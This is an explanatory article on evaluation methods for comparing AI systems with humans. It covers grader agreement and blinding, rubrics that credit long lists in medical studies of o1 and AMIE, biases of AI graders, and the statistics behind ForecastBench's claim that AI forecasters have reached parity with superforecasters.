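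Two graders can agree on most answers and still have a low kappa. In another experiment, two physicians graded the model's plans for further tests and agreed on 87 percent of them, but kappa was only 0.26. Nearly every plan had received the top mark. If two graders each pass 90 percent of answers at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of them. Agreement of 87 percent is then only 5 points above chance, out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of about 0.28. A report should therefore give both percentage agreement and kappa, and show how often graders used each score.

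When graders don't know which side wrote an answer, their random errors usually shrink a difference between the two sides rather than create one. If they mark each answer pass or fail and get the verdict wrong with probability e, whoever wrote it, the gap they observe is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. With a 10 percent error rate, a true lead of 20 points looks like 16.

The two graders also co-wrote the paper and, according to the preprint, had decided each patient's final diagnosis from the full medical record. Blinding limits the bias this could cause, but graders from outside the team would have been better.

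### What the emergency experiment found

| Stage | o1 | Better physician | Other physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage, eight at the next stage and two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. These are good results for o1, because both sides had the same text and the graders were largely blind. But two physicians are too few to represent the profession. Both were specialists in internal medicine, according to the preprint, and an emergency physician would be a more natural comparison at triage.

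The percentages measure how often the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, appeared anywhere among the five. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by a critic who writes as allenlimd, mistakenly describes the 67.1 percent as how often o1 ranked the correct diagnosis first.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation methods "exemplary". Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion, and nobody had to treat a patient in real time.

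### Physicians from an earlier study

News reports and commentators more often quoted a different result, 89 percent for the model against 34 percent for physicians. It comes from five written cases about what to do next for a patient, such as which tests to order. A group of 25 physicians helped develop the cases and their rubrics.

The o1-preview model answered each case three times. The physicians' scores are a historical comparator because they came from an earlier trial, in which 46 doctors completed a total of 197 cases using their normal reference sources.

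The 55-point gap is the difference between two medians. Brodeur and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which

score = group average + case difficulty + participant's usual level + random variation.

The adjusted gap, which allows for some cases being harder than others and for the same doctor answering several of them, was 48.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 38.3 to 58.5. In the preprint, where the model had answered each case only once, the gap was 49.0, with an interval from 31.7 to 66.3. The extra answers made the estimate more precise, but it is still based on five cases.

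The adjustment can't correct for differences in grading. Two physicians graded the new answers, all of which came from o1-preview, so they could hardly have been blind to the source. If they were more generous than the earlier trial's graders, part of the gap would come from the grading. Only an enormous difference in generosity would produce all 48 points, but a difference of five or ten points is easy to imagine.

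The critic raises this problem but wrongly says that the physicians had answered different cases. The team reused the physicians' cases, which removes a major objection to historical comparators.

If the old answers still exist, the researchers could correct for the change of graders fairly easily. They could mix a sample of the old answers with the model's, remove the stylistic clues and have new graders score everything together. If the doctors' answers averaged 34 percent in the trial and 40 percent when regraded, the change of graders would account for six points of the original gap.

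### Did the rubric reward long lists?

The critic's main objection, also posted as a letter on the *Science* website, is that the management rubric gave points for each listed item an answer included and mostly took none away for needless or wrong ones. By the critic's count, one question about unexplained weight loss had 22 items worth 19 points in total. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, the same as checking whether the patient had enough to eat. On such a question, a model that lists everything would outscore a doctor who orders only the four most useful tests.

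The critic gives another example from the experiment on test plans, which graders scored from 0 to 2. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests and four specialist consultations, and still scored 1, for "helpful". The critic's count is about right, since the version in the preprint has 30 lines of tests, some naming more than one. The critic calls one of the tests, a bone marrow biopsy, excessive, but the model had suggested it only if other findings pointed to leukaemia. The example still shows that a very long list could earn credit without losing any for its length.

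Long lists didn't always score well, however. For another patient, the model's plan of 20 tests scored 0 because it left out the one that mattered, the level of ammonia in the blood.

GPT-4, an earlier model, scored only 42 percent on the management cases under the same rubric, which is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. If a chatbot's habit of listing everything were enough to score 89 percent, GPT-4 should have done much better. However, o1-preview may have written far longer answers than GPT-4, so the comparison would be more convincing with word counts and the number of items in each answer.

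The critic also argues that the model's lead was small or absent on measures that tested focused judgment. The paper's other experiments support this claim less than they first appear to.

One measure was the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each answer included. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor should always consider. The model's median was 92 percent, not significantly higher than the physicians'. A longer list is more likely to include such conditions, so if long lists explained the model's success elsewhere, they should have helped it here too.

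On six diagnostic cases, the model's median score was 97 percent and the physicians' was 74 percent. The adjusted gap of 20.2 points narrowly missed statistical significance, but its confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the result is weak evidence that the model had no advantage. Scores were also capped at 100 percent, so no model could have beaten the physicians' median by more than 26 points.

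The experiment on probabilities is the best test of the objection, because listing can't help there. The model and 553 clinicians estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. By the figures in the preprint, the model's average error was smaller than the clinicians' in 11 of 12 estimates. For the probability of breast cancer after a positive screening result, the reference range was 3 to 9 percent, the model's median estimate was 2.8 percent, and the clinicians' was 50 percent. These numbers don't support the critic's decision to group this experiment with those where the AI's advantage was small or absent.

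Brodeur and colleagues report that the model also did better than a physician baseline on 101 published cases when only the first diagnosis counted. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from listing more items. The additive rubric probably still exaggerated the management gap, because it gave long answers extra chances to score with almost no risk of losing points. Measuring the exaggeration would require rescoring the answers with a penalty for needless items.

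### Penalising needless additions

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. A rubric lists 20 useful steps for a patient. One advisor's answer includes 18 of them and 15 needless steps, while another's includes 10 useful steps and nothing else.

| Scoring rule | Long answer | Focused answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: useful steps included, out of 20 | 90% | 50% |
| Precision: useful steps as a share of all steps listed | 55% | 100% |
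| One point per useful step, minus half a point per needless one | 10.5 | 10 |
| One point per useful step, minus one point per needless one | 3 | 10 |

The long answer scores much higher on recall but much lower on precision. If each needless step carries a penalty, the winner depends on the size of that penalty. The long answer has 8 more useful steps and 15 more needless ones, so the two answers tie when the penalty is 8/15 of a point, or about 0.53.

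Precision alone would be a bad rule, since an advisor could score 100 percent by naming one obvious test. Researchers can report recall and precision separately, but if they want a single score, they need to set the penalty before seeing the answers.

The penalty should reflect the harm. Suppose graders deduct 0.1 points for a needless blood test and 3 for a needless invasive procedure. If the long answer's 15 extras are 14 blood tests and one procedure, it loses 4.4 points and still wins 13.6 to 10. If they are ten blood tests and five procedures, it loses 16 points and finishes with 2.

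Graders also need a way to handle sensible steps that the rubric's writers didn't think of. They can mark each unlisted step as useful, harmless or harmful without knowing who suggested it. The rescoring of MIRA's medicine lists showed that an addition to the record can be a correct decision.

Limiting the length of answers is simpler. If both sides may name only ten steps, each has to decide which matter most. The emergency experiment had a similar limit of five diagnoses, although a physician who wrote only three would still have had fewer chances to be right than a model that wrote five. Researchers should tell both sides to give the full number of items allowed and report how many each gave.

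Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) went further in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* and had experts grade every item separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. They decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and finally whether its evidence was sufficient.

On the combined measure, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. A grader who counted only good points would have missed that the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms.

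However, this method can handicap the humans. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Suppose a human makes five excellent criticisms and then mentions four small slips as a courtesy. Only 56 percent of the human's criticisms are excellent, while an AI that stops after five equally good ones scores 100 percent. A fairer comparison would ask the humans to choose their five most important criticisms.

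### Credit for following guidelines

Rubrics can also favour the side that finds it easier to follow written rules. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, June 2026), Liévin and colleagues tested a new version of Google's medical system AMIE alongside 21 primary care doctors from India and Canada. AMIE and the doctors held text conversations with actors playing patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits.

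In the preprint *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), both sides could consult 627 British clinical guidelines. The scenario writers based each case on two of them and wrote a matching reference treatment plan. Blinded specialists then graded the plans on 15 items, six of which concerned guidelines.

The following results, for the first, second and third visits, come from *Nature*'s peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026).

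| Share of plans with a favourable grade | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall | 95%, 96%, 98% | 72%, 80%, 81% |
| Recommended appropriate treatments | 87%, 90%, 94% | 66%, 62%, 71% |
| Treatments followed the guidelines | 91%, 93%, 97% | 78%, 75%, 79% |
| Treatments cited a guideline | 100%, 100%, 100% | 92%, 91%, 86% |
| Chose relevant guidelines | 91%, 92%, 91% | 87%, 94%, 92% |
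| No conflict with guidelines, or a justified one | 88%, 86%, 85% | 81%, 82%, 83% |
| Avoided inappropriate tests | 91%, 91%, 88% | 82%, 86%, 90% |

A referee asked whether it was fair to judge doctors from India and Canada by British guidelines. The researchers acknowledged that the doctors might not know these guidelines well, but replied that the doctors could consult them throughout the study and had no time limit after each conversation. The results partly support this reply, since the doctors chose relevant guidelines about as often as AMIE did.

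Citing a guideline is a weaker measure of medical judgment. AMIE's software automatically retrieved guidelines, typically about six for each case, and required AMIE to attach citations to its plan, while doctors had to search for guidelines and type the references themselves, so a perfect score for AMIE on this item mostly shows that the software worked as designed.

The item on justified conflicts, which let graders accept a good reason for departing from the guidelines, is more informative. AMIE led by 13 to 18 points on following the guidelines for treatment but by only 2 to 7 points on this item, and none of those smaller differences was significant. Although the two items don't cover exactly the same decisions, this suggests that part of AMIE's lead came from following the text more strictly. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*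 (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center said that this strictness may or may not be an advantage with real patients, who often need flexibility.

Credit for following guidelines doesn't explain all of AMIE's success. Some of its largest leads over the doctors were in overall appropriateness and choice of treatments, although the guidelines may have influenced graders' views on both. AMIE also did not recommend significantly more inappropriate tests than the doctors, so its success is unlikely to come from listing many needless tests.

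A study with real patients would also need to grade plans on practicality and cost. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told Science Media Centre Spain that doctors had produced more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE in an earlier study with real patients. Liévin and colleagues report that blinded graders in that study found no significant difference in the plans' appropriateness or safety. Both can be true, and a rubric that left out practicality and cost would miss the difference Xing described.

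### What more graders and referees changed

In the AMIE preprint, one specialist graded each case. After a referee asked about agreement between graders, the researchers collected three grades per case and used the median. They reported kappas above 0.6.

The extra grades showed that one grader per case had been too few to measure two of the gaps reliably. In the preprint, AMIE was significantly better at choosing relevant guidelines on the first visit, by 92 to 76 percent. With three graders, that gap shrank to 4 points (91 to 87 percent) and was no longer significant, while AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness on the same visit grew from 14 points to 23.

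Another referee noticed that the preprint called the difference between 100 and 98 percent highly significant, with a p-value below 0.001. That was impossible because the test used only the cases in which one side passed and the other failed, and there were just two. If each side is equally likely to win such a case, the same side will win both half the time, so the correct p-value is 0.5. The authors traced the mistake to their software and found that it affected 5 of 45 tests.

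Blinding is also harder with conversations. A referee who tried AMIE said it "asked a lot of questions" and resembled a medical student. Specialists reading the transcripts could have noticed the same pattern. Researchers can't remove it without changing the consultation, so asking graders to guess the source is especially important in such studies.

### AI graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead, as Microsoft did for its diagnosis tool. But the model may give higher scores to longer answers, or to answers from its own family of models, because they resemble what it would have written.

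The AMIE team ran into this problem while developing the system, which is based on Google's Gemini. They used another Gemini model to compare AMIE's plans with the reference plans, and it chose AMIE's 75 to 95 percent of the time on average, depending on the criterion and the version of AMIE. Liévin and colleagues wrote that this fitted earlier findings that automatic graders favour machine-written text, and acknowledged biases towards longer answers and a model's own output.

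This result alone can't prove bias, because AMIE's plans may have been better. Two of the nine criteria were also explicitly about which plan was more detailed. The team used these grades to choose between versions of AMIE and relied on human specialists for the comparison with doctors. That was sensible, though a preference for length could still have influenced which version they chose. The winning design combined several drafts, and the team found that such designs produced more comprehensive plans.

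To check an AI grader, researchers should have blinded experts grade a random sample of both human and AI answers, then compare the AI grader's scores with the experts' separately for each side. Suppose the experts give the human answers an average of 72 points and the AI answers 78, while the AI grader gives them 70 and 85. The AI grader has widened the AI answers' lead from 6 points to 15. A high overall correlation between its scores and the experts' doesn't rule out this kind of bias.

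Researchers can test whether a grader favours longer answers by adding harmless repetition to some of them. The repetition doesn't improve the content, so the scores shouldn't rise. Comparing the scores of long and short answers wouldn't reveal this bias, because longer answers may contain more useful advice. If the grader chooses between two answers, researchers should also swap their order, as the AMIE team did by shuffling them.

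Graders' preference for their own model family shows up when models from different companies grade the same answers. Suppose company A's model gives A's answers 84 points and B's answers 79, while company B's model gives A's answers 80 and B's answers 85. Each grader scores its own family 5 points higher, so at least one is biased, and only the experts' grades can show which.

Adding more AI graders is a poor substitute for this check, because they may share the same habits. Kim and colleagues found that 21 percent of the criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3 percent between pairs of human reviewers. Three AI graders that agree may therefore provide much less independent evidence than three people who agree.

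## Analysing forecast scores and testing a claim of parity

Probability forecasts can be scored without graders, but researchers still have to decide what a gap between two average scores means, and whether the lack of a clear gap means that two forecasters are equally good. Both questions arise in a dispute over ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December, so the claim still depends on forecasts that people made in July 2024.

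### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Each market question comes with the probability that the market or the site's users currently give the event. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves.

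*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes two leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard ranks plain models without tools or the market price. The Tournament leaderboard ranks systems that are given the market price and may use search, extra training or several models at once. The parity claim concerns the Tournament leaderboard.

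The human baseline comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and assigned each of them 20 questions at random from a set of 200. Many chose to answer more, so each question received an average of about eight forecasts, and the researchers scored the median. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096. Members of the general public who were surveyed scored 0.121, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

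The superforecasters' 95 percent interval ran from 0.076 to 0.116 and the model's from 0.099 to 0.146. These intervals overlap, yet the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Each interval is wide mainly because some questions are much harder than others, but both sides answered the same questions, so the hard ones raised both scores. Karger and colleagues therefore tested the difference on each question. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference each time. If one forecaster is slightly better on every question, this paired test will detect it even when the separate intervals overlap almost completely.

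### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The newest AI systems can't be paired with the superforecasters in this way. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, acknowledged in January 2026, the two groups have no questions in common. A raw average would mostly show who had the easier set. The institute therefore estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. For dataset questions it fits a model in which

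score = forecaster's usual level + question's difficulty + random variation.

An invented example shows how this connects people and AI systems that never met.

| Forecaster | Brier score on 2024 questions | Brier score on 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | did not answer |
| Older AI model | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| New AI system | did not answer | 0.15 |

The older model answered both sets of questions, so the superforecasters and the new system can each be compared with it. The superforecasters beat it by 0.04 and the new system beat it by 0.05. After this adjustment, the new system is ahead by 0.01, although its raw score is nearly twice the superforecasters'.

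This works only if the gap between two forecasters would be the same on both sets of questions. Suppose harder questions widen the gaps, and the superforecasters would have beaten the older model by 0.08 on the 2026 questions. They would then have scored 0.12 and led the new system by 0.03. *An IRT forecasting model* applies a method from educational testing that can relax the assumption of equal gaps, because it also estimates how well each event distinguishes good forecasters from poor ones.

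The bridge can also weaken with age. A model trained in 2024 has less and less information about current events, which makes later questions look harder than they are and newer systems look better than they are. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, the institute excludes a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. A comparison between 2024 and 2026 then has to pass through a chain of models, and each link adds error. Four links with independent standard errors of 0.005 give the chain a standard error of 0.01.

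Market questions on the Tournament leaderboard don't need a chain, because the institute uses the squared error of the market price as the measure of difficulty. On the 57 market questions from the human round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the price. Their adjusted score is the difference, about −0.017, and a negative score means they beat the price.

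The assumption here is that a forecaster's lead over the price doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found that it is generally false, because forecasters tend to do better relative to the price when the price is close to 50 percent. But the superforecasters' mix of questions did not help them. Correcting for it changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006, slightly in their favour.

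Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Always answering 50 percent gives an index score of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. A reader correctly questioned the three researchers' claim that the index, like the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected result when they report their true beliefs. On a single question, the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 60 percent gets the best expected score by saying 100 percent. The distortion is tiny over hundreds of questions.

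The changing scale is a bigger problem. Before converting an adjusted market score to the index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions so far, and that average changes. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their lead over the price was still 0.017. The leading AI system scored 76.6 in August, one point ahead of the superforecasters, but comparing that score with their April figure would put it nearly four points behind.

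### The parity statement of July 2026

In its July post, the Forecasting Research Institute named a system from Cassi AI as the best on the Tournament leaderboard. It reported one-sided p-values for comparing each system with superforecasters: 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the direction tested, 41 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 41 percent chance that they are equally accurate.

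Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment because many concern one-off events. AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

The post listed several caveats. The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Results could shift as more questions resolved. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the evidence fitted parity better than an AI lead. Alexander cites this post to claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans, which goes further than the institute did. The Metaculus summer tournament also suggests that the gap is small, since Wilson reported that the professionals' lead was well within what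 chance could explain.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied later in July that the announcement came with "huge asterisks". The company sells human forecasts, so it loses if customers believe that AI does the job equally well, but readers can check its arguments against the published design. The institute does not seem to have answered the arguments one by one, but it addresses most of them in its caveats, earlier papers and plans.

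Good Judgment's best objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline from 2024. The institute accepts this limitation, and a new round would remove it for a while. Good Judgment also objects to how the superforecasters worked, so it expects a round like the last one to "merely reset the clock".

It says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas its own evidence from randomized trials shows that teams beat individuals. This is only partly right about the 2024 round. Roughly halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. However, the superforecasters could not revise their forecasts over the following months, which they would do for a client. The institute also fixes the AI systems' forecasts on the due date. The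 lack of updating makes the test less like real work, but it doesn't obviously favour either side unless people gain more from updating than AI does.

In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, Good Judgment added that its simplest commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the 2024 round. Doubling the number probably improves accuracy only slightly, and better discussion could help more than extra people. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight forecasts reduces the squared error from the true probability to 56 percent of one person's, and averaging 16 reduces it to 53 percent.

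The complaint about time pressure has some merit. Participants had nine days to answer 20 questions, but the researchers asked for a separate probability at up to eight dates for each dataset question, so a typical set would have needed about 100 probabilities.

Good Judgment also points out that developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions, so they can practise on such questions. The superforecasters first saw them in 2024. Such practice can produce real skill, but that skill may not carry over to the unusual questions a government or company would ask. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026. It also planned to add questions about ranges of values, which would partly answer the complaint that ForecastBench tests only yes-or-no questions.

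Some market questions are also similar to dataset questions. Good Judgment cites the institute's own examples, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A forecaster that leads on market questions therefore won't necessarily lead on questions about the novel political crises that the company says its clients ask about.

### Forecasters who copy the price

Market prices are usually accurate, so a forecaster can easily score well by repeating them, and a good score obtained this way is little evidence of judgment. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price in its prompt on 26 of 122 questions. Its median distance from the price was half a percentage point, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

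The superforecasters could see the market prices too. Dominus quotes one of them calling a price of 36 percent "about right" in their written reasons. The prices therefore gave AI no special advantage, but they make parity easier to find. Two forecasters who both stay close to the price will get similar scores even if one has much better judgment.

The institute runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the market price, and Dominus used these runs to measure how much the price helped. Without the price, the models had a median Brier Index of 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50 percent. With it, the median was 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on the whole the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse.

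The easiest way to score what a forecaster adds to a market price is to subtract the forecaster's squared error from the price's. If the price is 0.70 and the event happens, the price's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 0.80 has a squared error of 0.04 and scores 0.05, while one who copied the price scores 0. ForecastBench's adjusted market score is the same calculation with the sign reversed.

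On this measure, Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022 per question, and the superforecasters beat the price by 0.017. Copying the price can't by itself explain either lead, though luck might. Cassi does use the price. The version that Bastani and colleagues described in January compared its own forecast with the price and, if the two differed greatly, asked a language model to reconsider. This step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

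*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) points out that subtracting the market price's score can't change the ranking of forecasters who all answered the same questions, because it takes the same amount off everyone's score on each question. The subtraction still shows which forecasters beat the price.

It can also miss useful information. Suppose the price is 0.50 on every question. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to half of the events, of which 70 percent happen, and 0.05 to the rest, of which 30 percent happen. This forecaster is badly overconfident and has a Brier score of 0.2725, worse than the price's 0.25. But a client who has noticed the overconfidence can read 0.95 as 0.70 and 0.05 as 0.30, and will score 0.21.

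Vaticinus Research therefore measured how much a statistical model's predictions improve when it is given the forecast as well as the price. The improvement is measured in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. The overconfident forecaster above adds about 0.08 nats per question. In the 2024 round, the superforecasters added about 0.09. Over 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, standard AI models added about 0.001, which is like turning a 50–50 guess into 52–48, and newer models did no better than older ones.

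This seriously challenges the idea that general-purpose models have superforecasters' judgment. It is weaker evidence against the systems named in the July statement, because the institute ran most of the tested models with simple prompts. Outside teams' research systems did somewhat better, though Vaticinus Research considers that result fragile. The human figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions. Developers of forecasting systems wrote the preprint, and they may have an interest in showing that standard models are not enough.

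Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own explanation, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The test was a backtest, but any leakage of the kind Paleka and colleagues describe would have helped the AI, so leakage can't explain why it failed to beat the market. The small sample might explain it, because the Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled rate decisions a year and the test, which began with November 2024, covered little more than a dozen.

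### Why no significant difference does not mean equality

When a test finds no difference between two forecasters, they may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to tell them apart. Researchers often treat such a result as proof that there is no difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, concludes that language models can match or exceed expert forecasters on the grounds that its system's ForecastBench results were "statistically indistinguishable from human superforecasters".

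Suppose an AI's average score is really 0.05 worse than the experts', which is a large gap, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. A test with 20 questions will miss this gap about two times in three. If missing a gap counts as showing parity, a developer who wants to claim parity has an incentive to use as few questions as possible.

The July p-values have the same weakness. A one-sided p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.8 times the observed gap. DeepMind's system could therefore be somewhat better than the superforecasters or much further behind them than its score suggests.

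A claim of equality needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would still count as equal performance and is fixed in advance. The usual test calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out an AI lead beyond the margin and one to rule out a human lead beyond it. The invented results below show the AI's Brier score minus the experts', with a margin of 0.01.

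| AI's score minus experts' | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 | Equivalent |
| 0.002 | −0.030 to 0.034 | Undecided |
| 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.009 | Equivalent, although the AI is slightly worse |
| 0.020 | 0.012 to 0.028 | The AI is worse by more than the margin |

The first two studies found the same difference, which is not statistically significant in either, but only the first supports a claim of equality. The third found a significant difference that is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

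The margin depends on how the forecasts will be used. A forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off scores 0.01 worse than a perfect one, because 0.1² = 0.01. That error might be harmless to someone planning a holiday but expensive for a bank. The margin can also be compared with the rate of progress on ForecastBench, where Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. With a margin of 0.02, a forecaster more than a year behind would count as equal.

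Cassi's lead on market questions looks much less impressive by this standard. Cassi beat the market price by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat the price by 0.017, so Cassi's lead over them is about 0.005. Dominus gives a 95 percent interval for each figure. If the two errors are independent, which is plausible because the questions don't overlap, these imply a 90 percent interval for the lead from about −0.016 to 0.025. That range includes clear leads for either side, so with a margin of 0.01 the result is undecided. Parity may still be the best single guess, and the institute said only that AI had "likely" reached it.

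### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions needed to detect a difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences in Brier score and d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With s = 0.15 and d = 0.01, the answer is 7.84 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,760 independent questions. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many, about 7,060.

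Showing equivalence takes slightly more questions. If the two sides are exactly equal and the margin is 0.01, a study needs about 1,930 questions for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence. If the AI is 0.005 worse, which is still inside the margin, the study needs about 5,600. A buyer who only wants to know that the AI is not worse by more than 0.01 can use a one-sided test, which needs about 1,390 questions if the two sides are equal.

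The number of questions needed falls quickly if the two sets of forecasts are similar. The interval that Dominus reports for the superforecasters' lead over the price implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065. At that value, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 330 questions. Researchers should estimate the standard deviation from a pilot rather than borrow it from another study.

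Even 330 is far more than the 57 market questions behind the superforecasters' score. The institute gives the market and dataset halves equal weight, so those 57 questions count for as much of the superforecasters' overall result as their 521 dataset scores. More dataset questions would therefore do little to make the overall comparison more precise.

Many market questions also can't separate good forecasters from average ones. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. If an event is certain and the price is 0.97, a perfect forecaster beats the price by only 0.0009. If one side is 0.02 better on the uncertain questions and no better on the nearly settled ones, the gap on an even mix of the two is 0.01, which takes more questions to detect and is more likely to fall within the margin for parity. A report should give separate results for the uncertain questions.

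A new superforecaster round would allow a head-to-head comparison without the chain of older models, but it might still not settle the question of parity. With 200 independent questions, as in 2024, and a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.021. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test against market prices that had the same problem. It used 64 questions, which its authors considered too few to separate the AI from the market.

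### Luck among many entrants

A 5 percent significance level produces, on average, one false alarm in every 20 tests when no real difference exists. If 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market price and researchers tested each independently, about 26 would appear significantly better or worse by chance, roughly 13 in each direction. ForecastBench's entrants share questions, so their tests are not independent. The expected number of false alarms is still about 26, but they tend to occur together when a few surprising outcomes favour many similar models.

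Dominus ran this comparison on the 527 ForecastBench entries with enough resolved market questions. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction adjusts for the number of tests and aims to keep false alarms to 5 percent of the results declared significant. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without it, two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), were significantly better. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price. If all 90 were exactly as good as the price, about two would be expected to look significantly better by chance.

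Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the researchers chose as the human baseline in 2024, before anyone knew the results. It is much less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out in July because it was at the top of the leaderboard. Its position depended largely on the same outcomes that Dominus then tested, so its p-value still reflects the luck that helped it get there.

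A strict correction would divide the 5 percent level by 527 and require a p-value below 0.0001, which neither of them meets. But that standard is so strict that it could miss a forecaster who really is better. It would be better to use new questions. The institute could take the system that led on 16 July, leave it unchanged and score it only on questions it answers after that date, so that only one entrant is tested, and only once.

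Teams that submit several versions also get extra chances at a high score. Torchcast, another developer, held the top three places on the institute's preliminary leaderboard in July. If a company advertises its best entry, it should say how many entries it submitted.

### Questions that share an outcome

The sample sizes above assume that each question provides separate evidence, but outcomes are often linked. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races*, Good Judgment reported Brier scores of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska.

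Much of this lead came from one opinion about the election. The superforecasters gave the Democrats a better chance than Polymarket did in Iowa (52 percent against 43), Ohio (85 against 74) and Michigan (84 against 75), and the Democrats won all three. Those races account for about 0.011 of the 0.015 lead. If a national swing had given all three to the Republicans and changed nothing else, Polymarket would have led by about 0.021. The superforecasters may have judged the national mood better, but that is closer to one correct judgment than to 16 separate ones.

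If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, the number of independent questions they are worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r).

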